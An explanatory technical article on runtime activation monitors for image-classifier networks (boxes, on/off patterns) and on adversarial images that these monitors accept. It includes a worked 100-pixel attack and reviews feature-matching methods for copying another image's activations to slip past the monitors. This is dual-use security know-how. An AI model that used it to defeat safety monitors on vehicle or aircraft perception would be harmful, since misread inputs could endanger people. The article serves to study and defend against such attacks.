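# Adversarial inputs that neural network activation monitors accept

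## Classifiers, hidden activations and monitors built from training data

An activation monitor is a safety component that runs beside a neural network and compares the network's internal values for each input with a record of the values that the training data produced. If the new values fall outside the record, the monitor rejects the network's prediction and raises a warning. Engineers have proposed such monitors for perception systems in cars and aircraft, which take a camera image and output an answer such as "stop sign". An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Some adversarial inputs produce internal values that stay inside the record, so the monitor raises no warning when the network errs.

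Monitors of this kind exist because conventional monitors have no reference for checking perception. Most runtime checks compare a measured state with a rule, but Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a vision system has no independent measurement of whether a pedestrian is really there. The network's own confidence is not a safe guide either. When they ran 10,000 pictures of clothing through a classifier they had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

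### The network in two parts

A classifier network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and returns a new list. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and adds a constant. In most of the networks discussed here, it then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is the previous layer's output, the next layer's output is ReLU(Aa + b), where training has fixed the weights A and the constants b. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the largest value.

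The monitor reads the activations of one hidden layer, called the watched layer. Splitting the network f at that layer gives f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the input x into the watched layer's activations and h turns those activations into a class. Both monitors described below were tested on an MNIST network in which x has 784 pixel values and g(x) has 40 activations. The monitor receives g(x) and the predicted class, but not the image.

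Designers usually monitor a layer near the output. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) justify this choice in *Outside the Box* by explicitly assuming that activations in late layers are similar within a class and different between classes. Without a similar assumption, past activations would not indicate whether a new prediction is sound.

A monitor has to accept more than the exact activations recorded from the training data, because a new photograph almost never produces the same activations as an old one. It therefore uses an activation abstraction, which is a simple set that contains all the recorded activations and many others. The two main kinds of monitor differ in the shape of this set.

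### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each monitored neuron is active. They write 1 for an activation above zero and 0 otherwise, so the activations (0.7, 0, 2.1) and (0.01, 0, 50) both become the pattern 101.

To build the monitor, they run the training images through the finished network again. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, they add its pattern to the "comfort zone" of its class. They then widen each zone by a tolerance γ, adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If the zone holds only 001, a tolerance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. At runtime, the network predicts a class, and the monitor warns if the input's pattern is outside that class's zone.

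The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compressed data structure in which a lookup takes time at most proportional to the number of watched neurons. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for wider layers the designers use the gradient of the class's output to find the neurons that affect it most, watch only those, and let the others take any value.

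The monitor's usefulness depends on the tolerance. Cheng and colleagues chose it using validation images, which came from the same source as the training images but were not used in training. Their networks misclassified 1.19% of the MNIST images and 3.27% of the images in GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs. For GTSRB, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

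| Dataset | Tolerance γ | Images that trigger a warning | Misclassified share of those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A wider zone makes warnings rarer and more likely to be right, but the monitor also misses more errors. The MNIST figures imply that it flags about 69% of the network's mistakes on ordinary, non-adversarial digits at γ = 0 and only about 16% at γ = 2.

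### Boxes

Henzinger and colleagues keep the sizes of the activations and store ranges. Their construction handles each class separately:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network and collect the watched layer's activations, leaving out the images that the network misclassifies.
2. Divide the collected activation vectors into clusters of neighbours.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every watched neuron.

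The recorded ranges of one cluster define a box with one dimension per watched neuron. At runtime, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks only that class's boxes. It accepts the prediction if at least one of them contains the new activations.

In their worked example, the monitor watches a layer of two neurons. Five training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster, the box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network puts a new input in this class, the monitor accepts it with activations (0.03, 0.35) and rejects it with (0.03, 0.45). It also rejects the input with (0.40, 0.48), which lies in the box of the example's other class, because it checks only the predicted class's box.

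Clustering matters because a single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points in a plane. Three lie at the upper left, with x between 0.1 and 0.2 and y between 0.5 and 1.0. The other two lie at the lower right, with x between 0.6 and 1.0 and y between 0.2 and 0.3. A single box around all five has an area of 0.72, and its upper right corner is far from any of the points. Separate boxes around the two groups have a total area of 0.09, an eighth as much. Henzinger and colleagues use k-means, which groups points around k centres, and raise k until another cluster improves the fit by no more than a set threshold.

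The designer can also do the opposite and enlarge the boxes, stretching every range by some margin, when training data are scarce and tight boxes reject too many good predictions. For the traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues stretched the boxes by 10% and also allowed coarser clusters. On MNIST with five known classes, an enlargement factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. They also placed a separate monitor on each of several layers and accepted a prediction only if every monitor accepted it.

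A box needs two numbers per neuron, and checking an input against it takes a single pass through those numbers. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the box monitor took 2 seconds with four watched layers, while the on/off pattern monitor took 17 seconds with one. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took over two and a half minutes. On the 84-neuron layer, the pattern monitor ran out of memory. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pattern monitor, since its inventors had watched only a quarter of that layer, and later implementations store the patterns as plain arrays on a graphics processor instead of in a decision diagram.

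*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) puts boxes and patterns into one formal scheme and enlarges them to allow for small changes in the input. For each training image, the method computes a range guaranteed to contain each watched activation if every pixel changes by at most a chosen amount, and records the whole range. The calculation can also start from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before. Any enlargement also makes the monitor accept more activations.

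In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replace the box monitor's yes-or-no answer with a count, taken over several layers, of the watched values that fall outside the best-fitting box. An input inside a box still scores zero. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) attach a box monitor to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and build its boxes only from correct detections.

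### What the monitors were meant to catch

Henzinger and colleagues designed the box monitor to detect novel inputs, especially objects of a class that was absent from training. A digit classifier trained without 7s must still label a 7 as some other digit, and they wanted the network and monitor together to be able to answer "do not know". To test this, they trained each network on some of a dataset's classes and counted how many images of the missing classes the monitor rejected. Cheng and colleagues used on/off patterns for a slightly broader purpose, to flag any decision without a close precedent in training. In their example, the network classifies a scooter as a car, but with a pattern that no training car produced. Developers could also take frequent warnings as a sign that real-world inputs had drifted away from the training data.

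Neither design was built with an attacker in mind. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) attack box monitors in *Hack The Box*, but they concede that novelty detection was never in principle meant to catch adversarial inputs, and that accepting them might even be reasonable because they lie so close to legitimate images. Dario and colleagues take a stricter view. They classify any monitor that reads a network's internal values as a detector of wrong predictions, whatever its inventors called it, and say its evaluation should count the wrong predictions it misses. They name adversarial attacks as a known cause of errors on inputs that otherwise resemble the training data, so by their standard a monitor that accepts an adversarial input has failed. The stricter standard is right wherever a system relies on the monitor to stop errors in general, because a misread stop sign is equally harmful whatever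 caused the misreading.

### Adversarial inputs and attackers

Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly. An altered image x′ is adversarial if it is close to x and the network assigns it a different class, but a person would still give it the original label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the condition about the person's label in its account of such attacks in image classification. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong class in advance.

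Two measures of closeness are common. The L∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. On a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 by both measures, so it is the larger change in L∞ and the smaller one in L2. A claim that a network or a monitor withstands changes "up to 0.1" therefore means little without the measure.

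Changes too small to notice can still have a large effect inside the network, because they add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the sum increases by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea to a whole network in one step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), which moves each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the training cost J for the correct label y.

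How much an attack proves about a monitor depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separate three cases:

- An attacker who is unaware of the monitor works against the classifier alone. This is an unaware attack.
- An attacker with full knowledge has the monitor's parameters as well, which for a box monitor means the choice of watched layer and the bounds of every box. Such an attacker can mount a joint attack, a search for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
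- An attacker who knows only the type of monitor, and how its designers built it, lacks the finished monitor and the exact training data. The usual approach is to build a substitute from similar data, attack that with full knowledge, and hope that the result carries over to the original.

NIST uses the more familiar terms white-box for full knowledge of a system, black-box for minimal knowledge and gray-box for everything in between. The two schemes do not match exactly, because an attacker who is unaware of the monitor may still know every weight of the classifier. Most unaware attacks in the literature, including FGSM, use that knowledge. The unaware attack is the easiest test for a monitor. Carlini and Wagner assume that a monitor that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers, but a monitor that passes must still be tested against the joint attack.

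## What it means for an adversarial input to lie inside the abstraction

A monitor misses an adversarial input when the network misreads it and the activations still look normal for the wrong class. To state this exactly, take an image x that a person labels y and that the network also classifies as y. Fix a limit ε on the size of the change, in either L∞ or L2. An altered image x′ is an accepted adversarial input if it meets four conditions:

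1. x′ is within ε of x.
2. A person still gives x′ the label y.
3. The network predicts a different class, f(x′) = c with c ≠ y.
4. The activations g(x′) lie inside the abstraction of class c.

The fourth condition concerns the wrong class c because the monitor checks the class that the network predicts. If the abstractions of y and c do not overlap, the change must move the activations out of y's abstraction and into c's. Whether an input meets the condition also depends on the monitor. Changing the watched layer, tolerance or number of clusters changes the abstraction, so one monitor can accept an image that another flags.

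The monitor receives only c and g(x′), so it cannot check the first two conditions or distinguish an accepted adversarial input from a correct prediction with the same activations. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues list other ways to detect perception errors, such as comparing the output with a second sensor, physical laws or previous video frames. An activation monitor lacks the information these methods use, which comes from outside the network's processing of a single image.

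Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar use a similar formulation for their attack on box monitors. They look for an image very close to x that changes the network's prediction and that the monitor accepts. They leave out the person's label, which makes the search practical because a program can compute everything else. Someone then has to inspect the results, or choose ε small enough that inspection is unnecessary.

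Whether a change to an input is small enough is partly a judgement. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% at the lowest setting to 37.9% at the highest. They ask whether one of the most heavily brightened pictures, originally of a dog, should still count as a dog, and whether a few extra errors from changing random pixels would amount to an adversarial attack. None of the four conditions requires that somebody made x′ on purpose, although the word "adversarial" implies it. The monitor would also accept random noise that met all four.

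Yahiaoui and colleagues define a class's accepted region as the set of all inputs whose monitored values fall inside one of the class's boxes. An accepted adversarial input exists near x if some image within ε of x still has x's label y, lies in the accepted region of a wrong class and makes the network predict that class. In a fully connected ReLU network, the accepted region consists of flat-sided pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, every activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the sides of the box become linear inequalities in the pixels. A new piece can begin where a neuron switches. If n of the monitored values (taken before ReLU) have ranges that include both signs, a box can split into as many as 2ⁿ pieces. The designer builds the box from activations alone and does not control how close the pieces come to images of other classes.

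### Failures that look similar

An input from an unknown class can also lie inside the abstraction. Designers built box monitors to reduce this failure. The network cannot classify such an input correctly, so there is no correctly classified x to start from. An attacker can also cause the failure deliberately. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar describe an attack that slightly alters an input the monitor would reject until the monitor accepts it. In their example, a face recognition system admits an intruder as one of its authorised users. Their formulation keeps the network's prediction the same, so the attack changes only whether the monitor accepts the input.

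A natural misclassification is an unaltered image of a known class that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues call such cases in-distribution errors when the image resembles the training data. They argue that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would let these errors through, because the inputs are familiar. The errors that the on/off pattern monitor let through on ordinary MNIST digits were of this kind. Researchers can use a test set to estimate how often natural errors occur, but not how often adversarial inputs occur, because an attacker decides that.

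Published error rates often mix these cases. Wu and colleagues point out that a false negative, an input that the monitor accepts but should have rejected, can be either an unknown input or a known input that the network has misclassified. A monitor with few false negatives on unfamiliar pictures may therefore still accept most adversarial inputs.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar also formulate an attack that aims for a false alarm. The altered image keeps its correct prediction, but its activations leave the box of the correct class. The monitor then rejects a correct prediction, and a legitimate user of the face recognition system cannot get in. The third and fourth conditions both fail. The harm is a loss of service, which can matter for safety if the system has no safe way to continue without the prediction.

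### What the designers guarantee

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about the box monitor. Proposition 1 is that the monitor always accepts an input that was used to build it, because every box contains the activations it was built from.

Proposition 2 concerns an abstraction that has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction. Equivalently, every prediction it rejects is incorrect, so every warning is genuine.

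An input inside the abstraction is not necessarily classified correctly. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point's lying inside does not show that it belongs to the same class as the inputs used to build the abstraction. They suggest running another novelty detector in parallel to handle novel inputs that land inside.

Neither proposition rules out the four conditions. Proposition 1 covers only the inputs used to build the monitor. If x′ had been in the training set with its correct label y, the construction would have left it out, because the network misclassifies it. Proposition 2 covers correct predictions and rejected predictions, and the prediction for x′ is neither. For example, a monitor with infinitely large boxes has converged and satisfies both propositions, but it never warns.

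Guarantees for other activation monitors also apply to warnings. For on/off patterns, Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that a pattern reported as unseen really is unseen, and they expect this to make certification easier than it is for statistical detectors. The guarantee does not establish what an accepted pattern means.

Cheng proves a stronger result for monitors that allow for small changes to the training images. If such a monitor uses a single abstraction for all classes, it never warns about an image within Δ of a training image, where Δ is the largest change per pixel that the designer allowed for. It therefore always accepts an adversarial input made by changing each pixel of a training image by at most Δ. Acceptance is not guaranteed if each class has its own abstraction, because the monitor uses a different abstraction when the predicted class changes.

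When a box monitor accepts a wrong prediction, Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the abstraction is too coarse. They assume that late-layer activations keep the classes apart. If so, no training input of the predicted class should have produced activations near those of the misclassified input, so the box must cover space that contains no training activations, and finer clustering should help. An adversarial input x′ can violate this assumption, because a person puts it in class y while its activations resemble those of class c. A tighter box may then still accept it.

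### An example with 100 pixels

A very small network is enough to show this. Its input has 100 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every pixel can be made lighter or darker. The watched layer has two neurons with activations v1 and v2. Every weight is +1 or −1. The two neurons have equal weights on 50 of the pixels and opposite weights on the other 50. The network predicts class A if v1 > v2, and class B otherwise.

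The monitor has one box per class. A's box is [3, 5] × [0, 2], so v1 must lie between 3 and 5 and v2 between 0 and 2. B's box is [0, 2] × [3, 5]. The unaltered image gives activations of (4, 1). The network correctly predicts A, and the monitor accepts the input.

The attacker changes each of the 50 opposite-weight pixels by t, in whichever direction lowers v1 and raises v2. Each change shifts both activations by t, so they become (4 − 50t, 1 + 50t), except that ReLU keeps v1 from going below zero.

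| Change t | Activations (v1, v2) | Prediction | Box monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | A | accepts | correct answer |
| 0.025 | (2.75, 2.25) | A | warns | false alarm |
| 0.035 | (2.25, 2.75) | B | warns | error caught |
| 0.04 | (2, 3) | B | accepts | accepted adversarial input |
| 0.06 | (1, 4) | B | accepts | accepted adversarial input |
| 0.09 | (0, 5.5) | B | warns | error caught |

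The two activations meet at 2.5 when t = 0.03, and the network's label flips there. B's box accepts the image from t = 0.04 to t = 0.08, and at t = 0.06 the activations are in the middle of the box. A change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Nobody could label a plain grey square, so we have to assume that a person's label would still be A after this change. Given that assumption, the image at t = 0.06 meets all four conditions for any L∞ limit of 0.06 or more.

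The monitor gives a warning if the attacker stops as soon as the network gives the wrong answer, just past t = 0.03, because the activations are then in the gap between the two boxes. To get past the monitor, the attacker has to make the change about a third larger. Inputs between t = 0.02 and t = 0.03 on the same path produce the false-alarm attack, because the network still answers A but the activations have left A's box.

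An on/off pattern monitor does worse on this path. Both neurons are on in the original image and still on when the label flips, so the monitor accepts the image as soon as the network predicts B if B's stored patterns include on–on. They must include it if the designer built B's box tightly around the same training images. The upper limit of 2 for v1 then comes from an image of B with v1 = 2 and v2 of at least 3, which means both neurons were on. The example exaggerates the weakness because two neurons have only four patterns, while a layer of 40 has about a trillion. But the cause is the same in a large layer, because a pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron is active.

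Enlarging the boxes helps the attacker. With an extra 0.25 on every side, B's box begins at v1 = 2.25 and v2 = 2.75, and the change needed for acceptance falls from 0.04 to 0.035. False alarms also become rarer, because A's box now contains the image until t = 0.025 instead of 0.02. A margin of 0.5 would close the gap between the boxes on this path, so the box monitor would raise no false alarms and would accept the adversarial image as soon as the label flipped.

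Convergence has the same effect. If slightly altered images of A still count as inputs of class A, a converged box for A must contain every point on the path up to the flip. If images of B can be altered in the same way, B's box must reach (2.5, 2.5) from the other side. Proposition 2 then holds and all the warnings are genuine, but the monitor no longer warns between t = 0.03 and t = 0.04.

### Empty corners

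The coarseness of the boxes is a natural explanation for accepted errors, because the boxes contain empty space. Clustering reduces this space but does not remove it, because each box still stores every neuron's range separately and loses any relation between neurons.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, study the corners of the boxes, where this problem is most severe. They define a corner as a part of the box in which every neuron is within a small distance δ of its lowest or highest value. A corner is supported if at least one training input has activations there. In their two-neuron example, five training inputs define the box [0, 1] × [2, 3], and δ is 0.15. The inputs at (0.1, 2.9) and (0.9, 2.1) each support one corner. No input supports the corner where both values are low or the one where both are high, but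 the monitor accepts activations in both corners.

A box for d neurons has 2ᵈ corners, which is about 1.1 trillion for the 40-neuron MNIST layer. A training image can support at most one corner of a box if the low and high ends of each range do not overlap. Even if each of the 60,000 MNIST training images supported a different corner of a single box, fewer than one corner in 18 million would have support.

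To test what the network does there, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 unsupported corners far from the training data, sampled 10 points from each, and fed the points directly into the layers after the watched one. Points from many of the corners produced confident predictions. They then trained the network to give all ten digits equal probability at the corner points, changing only those later layers, which left the boxes valid. Accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

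A point in activation space is a threat only if some image produces it. The same researchers searched for such images by starting from a real one and minimising

−λ · crossentropy(f(x), y) + ‖g(x) − p‖₂,

where p is a point in the chosen corner. The first term rewards a wrong prediction, the second pulls the activations towards p, and λ sets the balance between them. One search turned a "1" into an image that the network read as a "4", with activations inside the intended corner. This comes close to the four conditions but does not quite establish them. Nothing in the formula keeps the image near the original, and the monitor in the paper accepts activations in any of its boxes, whichever class the network predicts. The search also had difficulty reaching a specific corner when δ was small, though the researchers could not rule out that suitable images existed.

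Several methods remove empty space from an abstraction. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which are boxes with additional diagonal limits on every pair of neurons. These cut off many of the corners, but octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds and detected more novel inputs with fewer false alarms. Wu and colleagues build separate boxes from the training images that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If new activations fall in both a "correct" and an "incorrect" box of the predicted class, their monitor outputs "uncertainty". Their MNIST network classified 99.76% of its training images correctly, which leaves only about 144 natural mistakes for building the incorrect boxes of all ten classes. Adversarial inputs need not resemble these mistakes.

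In the 100-pixel example, cutting off corners does very little to stop the attack. The attack enters B's box at a corner, since (2, 3) combines B's highest v1 with its lowest v2. Suppose no training image supports this corner and the designer removes it, with δ = 0.15. The monitor then starts accepting the image just above t = 0.043 instead of at 0.04. The path then runs through the interior of the box and still reaches the middle at t = 0.06.

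The middle of a box can also be empty, but shrinking the abstraction to fit closely around the training data does not stop the attacker, who can also change the 50 pixels on which the weights are equal. Changing each of those pixels by s changes both v1 and v2 by 50s. By changing both groups of pixels, none by more than 0.08, the attacker can move the activations to any point in B's box. For example, if a training image of B produced (1.5, 4.2), the attacker can reach exactly that point with t = 0.057 and s = 0.007.

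The altered image and the training image then give the monitor the same activations and the same predicted class. By Proposition 1 the monitor accepts the training image, so it must also accept the altered one, even if the abstraction contains only the recorded points. Two neurons that respond linearly to 100 pixels are unusually easy to control. In a real network, with dozens of monitored neurons behind several nonlinear layers, only experiments can show how closely a small change to one image can reproduce the activations of another.

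## Images altered to copy another image's activations

A small change to one photograph can make a network produce almost the same activations as it does for a completely different photograph. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) first demonstrated this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. The technique, feature matching, needs two images: a source, which the attacker alters, and a guide, whose activations the attacker wants to copy. If x is the source and z the guide, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

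‖g(x′) − g(z)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ,

where g gives the activations of the chosen layer and δ limits the change to any single pixel value. The search repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction brings the activations closer to the guide's. The formula contains no class labels, so a wrong prediction is only a by-product. Most of the experiments used δ = 10 on a scale of 255, which left little visible distortion and no visible trace of the guide.

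The main network was CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers copied activations at its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 neurons. CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs and never gave it the source's label. They repeated the test on five more networks: three trained on ImageNet, one on a collection of scenes called Places205, and one on a mixture of the two. Across these five, the label matched the guide's in 97% to 100% of cases.

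The altered image's activations also closely matched the guide's. Sabour and colleagues found the three training images with activations closest to the altered image's, excluding the guide, and compared them with the guide's own three nearest neighbours.

| Network | All three neighbours the same | At least two the same |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
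| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet, trained on Places205 | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet, trained on both collections | 85% | 100% |

Activations can be close to those of a natural image and still be unusual, if they differ in a direction in which natural images' activations don't vary. The researchers ran two further tests for this. In the first, they fitted a Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, centred it on the guide, and calculated how likely the copied activations were under it. In the second, they compared the directions from the guide to those 15 neighbours with the directions from the copy to the same neighbours. From an outlier, the neighbours would all lie in roughly the same direction. In both tests the copies looked like ordinary natural images from the guide's neighbourhood.

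Unlike images altered to copy another image's activations, adversarial images made only to change the label fitted poorly to a Gaussian model around their nearest neighbour. A monitor that catches attacks designed without regard to it may therefore rely on an abnormality that copying activations removes. This may also be true of detectors that measure density or distance in activation space.

### The argument from shared activations

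Sabour and colleagues did not test a monitor, but their results suggest a general argument that activation monitors will accept some adversarial inputs:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on the watched layer's activations and on what the network computes from them.
2. A small change to an image can bring its activations very close to those of a training image from another class.
3. The monitor accepts that training image.
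4. So the monitor also accepts the altered image, unless its activations fall just outside a boundary that the training image's activations lie within.

If the copy is exact, as in the 100-pixel example, the exception in the last step no longer applies, and tightening the abstraction does not help. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) makes the same point about classifiers, that no model built on a set of activations can distinguish images whose activations match.

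Monitors that use boxes or on/off patterns depend only on activations by construction. This remains true if the monitor watches several layers of a simple chain, because the earliest watched layer determines all the later ones, so the attacker has to copy that earliest layer. If the monitor watches only some of a layer's neurons, as the stop-sign monitor did, the attacker has fewer values to copy but must check the network's prediction separately, since the prediction also depends on the unwatched neurons.

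Designers build these monitors so that they accept a training image if the network classifies it correctly. The attacker doesn't need the training data, because any image that the monitor accepts can serve as a guide. Sabour and colleagues found that images altered to copy the activations of validation images were just as typical as those altered to copy the activations of training images.

That leaves two claims that need evidence: that close copies are possible, and that a close copy is close enough.

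### Different images with the same activations

A layer with fewer neurons than the image has pixels cannot keep all the information in the image. The MNIST monitors described earlier reduce 784 pixel values to 40 activations. There are at least 744 independent ways to change almost any image slightly without changing any of the 40 activations, as long as no neuron switches on or off.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues study what happens when a network discards information that people need to recognise the object. They call this excessive invariance and attribute the loss of information to operations such as ReLU and subsampling, which drops some values altogether.

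To measure how much a classifier ignores, researchers built an invertible network, whose output contains enough information to reconstruct the image exactly. Part of the output is the list of class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was a competent classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG-19, a standard design. A feature-matching search on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, produced approximately the same effect.

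Images with completely different content can share a network's output exactly, so the leftover distance in Sabour's experiments need not be a fundamental barrier to copying. Jacobsen and colleagues also point out that the same image can be described either as a version of the source, altered so that the prediction changes but a person's label does not, or as an image with different content from the guide but the same activations. Feature matching can be seen as searching all the images that share the guide's activations for one near the source.

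Excessive invariance guarantees that there are many candidate images, but not that any of them is near the source. The exact result also concerns class scores, which come after the layers that a monitor usually reads. In the invertible network, two different images can never share the whole final output, so a monitor that also read the ignored values would at least have the information to tell them apart.

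A small change to an image can make its activations match another image's because the network is sensitive to changes in certain directions. Salman and colleagues measured this sensitivity in the image encoder of ImageBind, a vision transformer with 630 million parameters that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 activations. The activations changed about 100 times as fast in the directions chosen by the matching search as in random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as in directions that have almost no effect on the activations. Matching worked on every image they tried, and also on other transformers such as BEiT and Swin. They set no explicit limit on the change, but it was so small that they had to multiply the pixel differences by 50 to display them.

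Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights (chosen to be orthonormal, so that they do not stretch some directions more than others) and could copy activations at the last hidden layer as closely as in the trained network, so training does not seem to cause the vulnerability. The near-linearity of networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as the explanation for ordinary adversarial inputs, does not fully explain it either. When Sabour's group replaced CaffeNet with a linear approximation around the source, the search removed no more than about a fifth of the distance to the guide.

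### Earlier layers and small images

Activations are much harder to copy in layers near the input. The table shows the distance remaining between the altered image and the guide in CaffeNet, as an average percentage of the distance between the source and the guide.

| Layer copied | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 79% | 66% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
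| Last hidden layer | 32% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 5% |

At the usual limit of 10, the search removed 88% of the distance at the last hidden layer and only 34% at the early one. Although activations were harder to copy at the early layer, designers chose late layers because they expect activations to separate the classes there. At an early layer, the boxes of different classes are likely to overlap, and the source's own activations may already lie inside the wrong class's box, so the attacker would not need to copy anything. It makes more sense to monitor early and late layers together and accept an input only if it passes at every one, as Henzinger and colleagues did with their box monitors.

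*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a detector that finds, at every layer, the 75 training images whose activations are closest to the new input's. It predicts the class with the most support among those images' labels and reports a "credibility" score, which is low when unusually many of the neighbours belong to other classes.

Papernot and McDaniel attacked their detector with feature matching at the first layer, hoping that a match there would carry through to later layers. Their guide was the image of another class whose first-layer activations were already closest to the source's. The attack changed the detector's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it succeeded for 70.0% of images with changes of up to 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argue that many of these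 successes were not really adversarial, because the altered images had become ambiguous or showed the wrong digit even to a person.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how often a monitor would fail to flag an altered image. They count all changed predictions, including those with low credibility, which the system could still have flagged. They also underestimate what a better attack can do. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the detector and attacked it on MNIST with changes of up to 0.2. First-layer feature matching reduced its accuracy from 98.8% on unaltered digits to 88.9%, while their own attack reduced it to 17.4%.

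The stronger attack alters an image to bring its activations at every layer close enough to those of many training images of the wrong class for them to count as neighbours, rather than copying any one image. Average credibility was still low, at 0.10 compared with 0.66 for unaltered digits. With a limit on the L2 size of the change instead, accuracy fell to 0.6% and average credibility rose to 0.38. The average L2 size was 3.4, the same as shifting every pixel by 0.12. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that no credibility threshold would catch their attacks without also rejecting many ordinary digits. They concede that a few of their altered images looked like a different digit, such as 4s whose tops had closed to form 9s.

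Small images seem to be harder to attack this way. Sabour and colleagues report that feature matching worked for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, but that for others they had to allow such large changes that traces of the guide became visible. Results on MNIST may therefore make activation monitors look safer than they would be on larger photographs. Sabour and colleagues also had trouble with a version of CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles.

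### Adversarially trained networks

The best evidence that close copies are not always possible comes from adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50 networks trained with and without adversarial training. They ran feature matching on the last hidden layer and limited the L2 size of the change to the image.

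In networks with ordinary training, small changes to a source image consistently brought its activations close to those of the guide, the image being copied. In adversarially trained networks, the activations did not get close until the limit on changes to the source was far larger than the changes the network had learned to withstand. Even under tight limits, recognisable features of the guide began to appear in the altered image. An attacker who copies the guide's activations in an adversarially trained network therefore tends to copy its appearance as well, and with large enough changes a person would no longer give the image its original label.

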